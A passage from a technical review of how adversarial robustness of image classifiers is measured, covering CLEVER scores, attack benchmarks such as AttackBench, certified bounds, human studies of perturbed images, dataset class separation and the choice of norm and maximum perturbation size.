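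They also argue that an attack on one model cannot transfer to a model that requires a larger perturbation. This assumes the measured distances are the true ones. If the attack had missed smaller perturbations on the more resistant model, a transferred image might have revealed them.

Their ARA of 0.0197 for CIFAR-10 may be correct, but the true value could be lower because they measured it with one gradient-based attack, and their penalty flattens the gradients of the raw scores around the training images. They note that a zero gradient at an image does not guarantee a safe neighbourhood around it, because the loss may rise sharply just beyond.

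### The CLEVER score

CLEVER was an attempt to avoid the problem by estimating a lower limit on d without running an attack. The idea starts from a sound theorem. Let g be the margin, the raw score of the predicted class minus that of some other class, and let L be the steepest slope of g anywhere within a distance R of the image. The margin cannot fall faster than L per unit of distance, so no perturbation shorter than the following can make the other class win:

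lower limit = min(g / L, R)

For example, if the margin is 2 and the steepest slope is 40, no perturbation shorter than 0.05 can change the prediction, provided R is at least 0.05.

Nobody can check the slope at every point, so CLEVER measures it at randomly chosen points and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope, L. If the sample misses the steepest points, the estimate of L is too small and the limit is too large. If L is 40 but the estimate is 25, the limit would be 0.08, although a perturbation of 0.05 might succeed.

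Goodfellow used the rounding example to show how badly this can go. Every sampled slope is zero, so the CLEVER score is the one a constant, extremely robust model would get. To answer the objection that the theorem does not apply to functions with sudden jumps, he replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which satisfies the theorem's conditions. He made the ramps so narrow that random points almost never land on one. His broader complaint is that CLEVER only estimates a bound, without guaranteeing it, and gives no warning when it fails.

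CLEVER's developers replied a few months later. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, calculate the slopes as if the rounding were absent, the same remedy that Athalye and his co-authors use for shattered gradients. They tried this on an ImageNet network with 100 images. The other class was the network's second choice, and the table gives the average L2 score:

| Step before classification | CLEVER score |
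|---|---|
| None | 0.142 |
| Rounding colours to 3 bits | 0.102 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 |

Neither step raised the CLEVER score, so the masking no longer inflated it. All three values were also below 0.206, the average distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack found on the same images.

The reply answers the rounding example but not the complaint about silent failure. Weng and colleagues could work around the masking because they knew which step caused it, and Goodfellow had already granted that a user who knows the cause might get reasonable estimates. A user unaware of the masking would still get a high score and no warning.

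### Taking the smallest distance from several attacks

Any error in an attack's distance is an overestimate, so the smallest distance that any attack finds is always the best estimate. This minimum has to be taken separately for each image. Suppose one attack returns distances of 0.02, 0.09 and 0.04 for three images, and another returns 0.05, 0.03 and 0.04. Their averages are 0.05 and 0.04, but the smallest distances for each image average 0.03. Using only the second attack because its average is lower would give the first image a distance of 0.05, which is 2.5 times the 0.02 that the first attack found.

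AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks, applies this rule to a whole pool of them. As Scionis and colleagues describe it, the "attack frontier" is the robustness curve one gets from the smallest distance that any attack in the pool finds for each image. AttackBench then scores each attack by how close its own curve comes to the frontier. Let ε₀ be the size at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, and measure the area under each curve from 0 to ε₀. The Attack Optimality Index is:

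AOI = (A · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A · ε₀ − area under the frontier)

A · ε₀ is what the area would be if no attack succeeded, so the index is the area that one attack removes as a share of the area that the whole pool removes.

An attack can have a high index and still overestimate distances substantially. Suppose the frontier for the ten images is exactly right, with ε₀ = 0.09 and an area of 0.030. An attack whose distances are all 20% too large has an area of 0.0342 over the same range, so its index is (0.081 − 0.0342) / (0.081 − 0.030), or 92%. But it gives S as 0.06 instead of 0.05. In this example, each percentage point below 100% corresponds to overestimating the distances by about 2.4%.

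Running every attack at full length takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues looked for smaller groups of attacks that come close to the frontier. Their program starts with no attacks. At each step, it gives more queries to one attack, picking the increase that raises the average index most per added query. It stops when it reaches the query limit or when no increase would raise the index. The candidates included runs from several random starting points and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. The program chose its groups using 17 models, and the researchers tested those groups on 13 others.

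The next table gives the average index on those 13 models, calculated from the published values, for AutoAttack and for groups limited to 4,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The last two columns show the number of models on which the group did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Models, 4,000 | Models, 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
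| L2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| L-infinity | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The differences are small in the L-infinity norm, for which researchers have tuned their attacks for years. They are larger in L2, even at the single perturbation size that AutoAttack normally tests. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left an accuracy of 20.3% at an L2 size of 3.0, while the groups of minimum-norm attacks lowered it to 16.8% with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000. About a quarter of the accuracy measured with AutoAttack was therefore due to its failure to find perturbations that exist at that size.

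A frontier's accuracy depends on the attacks in its pool. If every attack overestimated every distance by the same factor, each would match the frontier and have an index of 100%. This is a real risk when the attacks are similar, and every attack in this pool follows gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their groups of attacks cannot faithfully evaluate models that mask gradients or contain steps that have no gradient. All of the attacks would fail on Goodfellow's rounding network.

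AutoAttack has an advantage here because one of its four attacks is Square Attack, which exposed XGBoost's vulnerability. Computing the frontier requires only a distance for each image, so anyone can add a gradient-free attack to the pool. Adding one can only lower the frontier or leave it unchanged.

### Bounds from below

A proof can limit the error because the size up to which a verifier certifies an image is never larger than d. The true curve therefore lies between the certified and attacked curves, and the true values of S and the ARA lie between those computed from the two curves.

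For example, if a verifier can certify each of the ten images up to half the distance that an attack found, then S is between 0.025 and 0.05, and the ARA is between 0.0105 and 0.021. If one model's certified curve lies above another model's attacked curve at every size, the first model is more robust at every size, and no future attack can reverse that. Comparing two attacked curves cannot guarantee this, because a stronger attack could lower the higher curve.

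Exact verification would close the gap between the measured size and the true one, but the computation it needs rises steeply with the size of the network. Weng and colleagues reported in 2018 that verifying one input to a network of a few hundred neurons could take a few hours. Faster methods prove a safe size smaller than the true one, and many work only on networks designed or trained with the proof in mind. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that defences tested only by attack often appeared orders of magnitude more robust than any that came with a proof. They added that a proof usually covers particular images, so even a perfect verifier would leave some uncertainty about new ones.

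Randomized smoothing scales to larger networks, but its guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network's single answer. The accuracy researchers can prove is still far below the accuracy they measure under attack. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 size of 0.5, the better of the two smoothed networks that Sun and colleagues compared in 2024 had a certified accuracy of 49.6%. In the 2026 tests by Scionis and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 77.1% accuracy against both AutoAttack and the 12,000-query group. These are different networks, so part of the gap may be a real difference in robustness. The rest could come from proofs that understate robustness or from perturbations that no attack has found yet.

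## When a perturbation is too large to count: norms, datasets and changed labels

Even with a perfect attack, it would be unclear what a robustness curve means at large perturbation sizes. The curve counts a prediction as right if it matches the label of the original image, which makes sense only if that label still fits the altered image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state this premise using an oracle O, an ideal judge who knows the true class of every image:

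O(x + δ) = O(x) whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The chance-level perturbation size (S) and the accuracy-robustness area (ARA) can take in changes large enough for the premise to fail.

### Where the original label stops being right

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the premise that a perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged certainly fails by an L-infinity size of 0.5. An attacker can then turn every image the same grey, so no image still shows a cat or a truck.

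For typical photographs, the premise fails well below an RMSE of 0.5. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, put the typical L2 distance between two 224 × 224 ImageNet images at about 130. The average squared distance between two random images is twice the average squared distance from an image to the mean image. A typical image is therefore about 130/√2, or 92, from the mean image, which is an RMSE of 0.24. An attacker allowed that much can replace a typical photograph with the mean image, which is a featureless blur.

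A much smaller perturbation can also change what an image shows. Tsipras and colleagues attacked networks using L2 limits far above those used in training. One of their datasets, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of ImageNet's animals into nine broad classes.

| Dataset | L2 limit in training | L2 limit in the large attacks | RMSE of the large attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 | 0.14 |
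| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 0.085 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 | 0.10 |

Attacks on ordinary networks produced what looked like noisy versions of the original images, but attacks on adversarially trained networks often produced images that people could take for another class. According to Tsipras and colleagues, perturbations of these sizes could "truly change the class", so training against them would be impossible.

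Woods and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network has an S of about 0.07, which corresponds to an L2 size of 3.9. This L2 size is more than four fifths of the size in the table.

Suppose an attack turns a picture of a deer into one that everybody sees as a horse. On the robustness curve, the answer "horse" then counts as an error and "deer" as a success. Let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's true class. A model that always agreed with people would have a minimal adversarial distance, d, of ε* for that image. A model that ignored the change would have a larger d, so its wrong answer could increase its S and ARA.

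### Models that ignore real changes

Tramèr and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance. They argue that robustness up to a fixed size cannot prevent both kinds of mistake:

1. Norms do not match what people see. Some perturbations that leave the class unchanged are larger than others that change it.
2. If a model is robust only up to ε*, a larger but harmless perturbation may still fool it.
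3. If a model is robust beyond ε*, it gives the wrong answer when a perturbation of size ε* really changes the class.

Two ImageNet photographs illustrate the first step. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an L2 change of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took 22. Random noise with the same L2 norm was imperceptible. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, an L2 change of 19 is an RMSE of only 0.05.

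Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure good enough to solve the problem is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one could classify any image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example.

They tested the argument on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new label:

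| L-infinity size | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One of the tested models was proven to have at least 87% accuracy, measured against the original labels, under every perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 digits the program altered by that amount, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's answers 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

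Robust models did worse than an undefended one. On the digits that the program had successfully changed at size 0.4, an undefended network's labels matched people's labels 51% of the time. Labels from a defence called Binary-ABS matched 8% of the time, although its robust accuracy at that size was 60% and a robustness curve would rank it far above the undefended network.

A model can ignore such changes and still do well on the MNIST test set because the digits are centred and straightened. This makes a crude feature such as the number of bright pixels helpful for identifying an 8, although it would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. Tramèr and colleagues found that training with small rotations and shifts made models' labels match people's more often, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

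According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it is still an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps or hurts when a large perturbation leaves the model's answer unchanged.

### What people see in attacked photographs

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues thought the problem was not yet apparent on complex photographs because no model was robust enough. By 2024, it had appeared on CIFAR-10 at the standard L-infinity size of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong.

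The three people were 25% less accurate on average on these images than on the unaltered versions. An image counted as valid if two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, some of which showed nothing recognisable. On 39% of the 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the network because the image now seemed to show another class.

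If people had classified all 7,371 other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. More than a quarter of its errors at the standard perturbation size therefore counted as errors only under the original labels.

Three judges from the research team are a small sample, and the 90.46% figure depends on an assumption about images they did not classify. Because the attack targeted the network, a perturbation designed to fool people might have lowered the judges' accuracy further. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports similar cases on CIFAR-100, again at 8/255. Observers overwhelmingly saw one altered house as a road and consistently saw an altered sea as a mountain. The paper describes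 such cases as "not infrequent" but does not count them.

Gaziv and colleagues measured how human accuracy falls as the perturbation grows. They showed photographs from Restricted ImageNet to 119 people for a fifth of a second each and asked them to choose among the nine classes. Perturbations designed to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people, even at an L2 size of 30. Perturbations of that size designed to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50 led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

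With nine classes, chance is about 11%, so people's accuracy had fallen roughly to chance at an L2 size of 30. This is an RMSE of 0.077, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet images. It can be considered an upper bound on S for people, since a better attack might have fooled them with a smaller perturbation. It is also a rough ceiling for models on this task, because a model with a much larger S would still predict the original labels for images that most people no longer classified that way. For the same loss of accuracy, people generally needed about twice the perturbation that a second robust network did.

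The attack could also choose what people saw. When it aimed at one particular wrong class, people picked that class 60% of the time.

Robust networks do not necessarily draw the line between classes where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers labeled differently. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made with it, while the majority answer of other people matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time.

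The figures are near 50% partly because of the experiment's design. The two classifiers gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them agreed with each person, and the average had to be about 50%. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A large d therefore means that the decision boundary is far away, though it may still be in the wrong place.

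### How the dataset sets the scale

Human studies are expensive, so Risse and colleagues looked for a scale in the data. They measured how far images are from the nearest image of a different class. The smallest such distances, with the L2 values converted to RMSE, are:

| Dataset | L-infinity | L2 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 3.03 | 0.108 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.36 | 2.00 | 0.071 |
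| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 3.61 | 0.065 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.27 | 5.24 | 0.047 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.016 |

An L-infinity size of 0.3 is well below the smallest distance for MNIST but more than four times the smallest distance for traffic signs. A perturbation size that is modest on one dataset can therefore be too large for any classifier to withstand on another.

Suppose two images of different classes are a distance D apart. If the attacker can move an image by up to D, a classifier that withstands every attack on one image must misclassify the other even when it is unaltered. If the limit is D/2, the attacker can move both images to the midpoint, so no classifier can withstand every attack on both. Now let D be the smallest distance between any two classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that a perfectly accurate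 and robust classifier exists when the limit is below D/2. It assigns each input to the nearest class. This works because an image moved by less than D/2 is still less than D/2 from its own class and more than D/2 from every other.

For CIFAR-10, half the smallest L2 distance between images in the sample is 1.8, or an RMSE of 0.033. The best network of Woods and colleagues has an S of 0.07, about twice that. This does not make the S value wrong, because the limit comes from the two closest images, and most pairs are much further apart.

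The smallest distance also shrinks as the sample grows. Risse and colleagues found an L-infinity distance of 0.27 among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and Yang and colleagues found 0.212 among all the training images. Half of 0.212 is 0.106, which is still more than three times the standard attack size of 8/255. Yang and colleagues conclude that the data allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust at standard attack sizes.

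Distances between classes in a dataset can suggest that a perturbation is too small to change an image's class when it isn't. In the full MNIST training set, the smallest L-infinity distance between classes is 0.737, so a perturbation of size 0.3 is less than half that distance. Risse and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect robustness at 0.3. Yet with perturbations of that size, Tramèr and colleagues changed the label people gave to more than a fifth of their digits. A dataset doesn't contain every image that people would call a 3 or a 5, so the nearest example of another class in the data may be much further away than the nearest image that people would label differently.

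The distance between classes is also a poor guide to how large training perturbations should be. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), training on CIFAR-10 gave the best overall accuracy when the perturbations were less than a fifth of the size implied by class separation.

### Limiting the attacker to the nearest data point

Another option is to keep the large perturbations but forbid those that bring an image closer to a different data point. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, define such an attacker. The Voronoi cell of a data point is the set of all inputs that are closer to it than to any other data point. The attacker must stay inside both this cell and the usual limit:

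allowed inputs = (Voronoi cell of x) ∩ (inputs within ε of x)

*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) used Voronoi cells for training. Kim and colleagues later added the limit ε and used the combination to measure robustness.

In their example, the point (1, 1) belongs to class A and the point (2, 1) to class B. An ordinary attacker with an L2 limit of 1 can move either point onto the other, so the classifier must get one of them wrong. The Voronoi attacker has to stop before the midpoint, so a classifier can get both right. When ε is less than half the smallest distance between any two data points, both attackers can make the same perturbations.

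Kim and colleagues prove that the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest data point, is the most robust classifier against an attacker limited only by the cells. Its accuracy on those data is 100% at every perturbation size, so it never reaches chance, and its S and ARA are infinite. Other models' curves can also level off above chance once the attacker has reached the edges of the cells. An area score based on this attacker would therefore still need a maximum perturbation size.

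The cells do not prevent excessive invariance in photographs either. The goldfinch photograph with a pineapple in place of the bird is at a distance of only 19 from the original, while ImageNet images are typically 130 apart. The altered photograph is therefore probably still in the original's cell, where the right answer is supposed to be "goldfinch". Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure applies only to a fixed set of data points and does not cover how a model handles new ones.

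### Does RMSE make datasets comparable?

Woods and colleagues chose RMSE "for consistency across datasets", because it does not grow with the number of pixels. Whether this makes scores comparable depends on how the larger images differ from the smaller ones.

Suppose someone enlarges a CIFAR-10 image to 224 × 224 pixels by replacing each pixel with a block of 49 copies, and the classifier first averages each block. The smallest successful perturbation now repeats each pixel's change 49 times. Its L2 length is seven times as large but its RMSE is the same, so RMSE is the right measure here. Suppose instead that the original image fills a small patch of a 224 × 224 photograph, and the classifier looks only at that patch. The smallest successful perturbation has the same L2 length as before, but its RMSE is one seventh as large, which makes the classifier seem less robust only because the picture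 has more background.

Real datasets also differ in ways that dividing by the number of pixels cannot correct. CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs both have 3,072 values per image, so converting L2 to RMSE divides both by the same number, and the smallest distance between classes is still four times as large for CIFAR-10 as for the traffic signs.

The highest ARA that Woods and colleagues report is 0.0197 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0053 on ImageNet. This 3.7-fold difference does not mean that the CIFAR-10 network is 3.7 times as robust, because ImageNet has 100 times as many classes, many of them hard to tell apart, and the ImageNet network has lower clean accuracy. It is safer to compare each network with an ordinarily trained one of the same type on the same dataset. Measured this way, ARA improves about fifteenfold on CIFAR-10 and thirteenfold on ImageNet.

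### Changing the norm

RMSE is a rescaled L2 length, so an ARA measured in RMSE describes robustness to L2 attacks. For a linear classifier, which predicts one of two classes from the sign of w · x + b, results for one norm can be converted exactly into results for another. Göpfert and colleagues give the distance from an input to the decision boundary in three norms:

- L1 distance = |w · x + b| / (largest absolute weight)
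- L2 distance = |w · x + b| / (L2 length of w)
- L-infinity distance = |w · x + b| / (sum of the absolute weights)

The numerator is the same for every norm, and the denominator does not depend on the input, so changing the norm multiplies every distance by the same constant. The robustness curve stretches or shrinks but keeps its shape, and S and the ARA are multiplied by that constant.

The constant differs between classifiers, however, so their ranking can change. Suppose classifier A has 3,072 weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and |w · x + b| is 3.07 for every input. Classifier B has a single weight of 1 and ignores all the other values, and its |w · x + b| is always 0.3. If both are always right without an attack, every input's d, and therefore S, is:

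| Classifier | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.7 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A is more robust in L1 and L2, but B is thirty times as robust in L-infinity. An attacker who can change every value slightly defeats A easily, but B ignores 3,071 of those values, so changing them has no effect on it.

If the boundary is curved, the shape of the robustness curve can change too. Göpfert and colleagues use a parabola, x₂ = x₁², as the boundary. Take two inputs below it that are both at an L2 distance of 1, one directly under the lowest point and one beside a stretch with a slope of 1:

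| Input | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.21, −0.46) | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |

With these two inputs, the L2 curve drops from 1 to 0 in one step. The L1 and L-infinity curves drop in two, and the input that is easier to attack in L1 is harder to attack in L-infinity. No single constant could convert one curve into another.

Göpfert and colleagues give only inequalities for models in general. A perturbation's L2 length is at least its L-infinity size, and at most that size times the square root of the number of input values. On CIFAR-10, a model with an S of 0.03 in L-infinity could therefore have an S anywhere between 0.0005 and 0.03 in RMSE. Assessing robustness to both kinds of attack requires measuring both curves.

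Göpfert and colleagues add that no norm can reproduce human perception. A norm gives a perturbation the same length on every image, but people notice it more easily on some images than on others.

### Stopping at a maximum size

If large perturbations change the true class, one remedy is to count the area only up to a maximum perturbation size. The maximum could be the size at which people notice a change. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), for example, describes a survey that asked people whether bird photographs had been altered, at L-infinity sizes from 1/255 to 8/255. The maximum could also be the size at which people change their answers about the class, or half the smallest distance between classes.

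The objection is that this brings back the choice that the ARA was meant to avoid, and the choice can matter a great deal. If the curves of the two main CIFAR-10 networks that Woods and colleagues compared are straight lines, the areas above chance are:

| Maximum RMSE | Reason for stopping there | Mądry and colleagues | Woods and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | Usual L2 attack size of 0.5 | 0.0062 | 0.0049 |
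| 0.033 | Half the smallest L2 distance between classes | 0.0121 | 0.0147 |
| None | Accuracy reaches chance | 0.0121 | 0.0204 |

With a maximum perturbation size of 0.033, the network of Woods and colleagues still leads, but by 21% instead of 68%. More than a quarter of its area lies beyond 0.033, where the data no longer guarantee that a perfect classifier exists. The ranking reverses at a maximum of about 0.024.

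A maximum measured from the data or from people is easier to defend than one chosen out of habit, because others can check the measurement. But any single maximum will be too large for some images and too small for others. The pineapple and the imperceptible noise, for example, had the same L2 length. Kim and colleagues point out that attackers have fooled certified models with perturbations that are large in norm but barely change what the image shows. A strict maximum would exclude those failures.

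Bartoldson and colleagues remove individual images that the attack has made invalid, instead of setting a stricter maximum perturbation size. This deals with the changed labels directly, but the list of invalid images comes from attacks on one network. An attack on another network would alter the images differently, so people would have to judge the images again for each new model.
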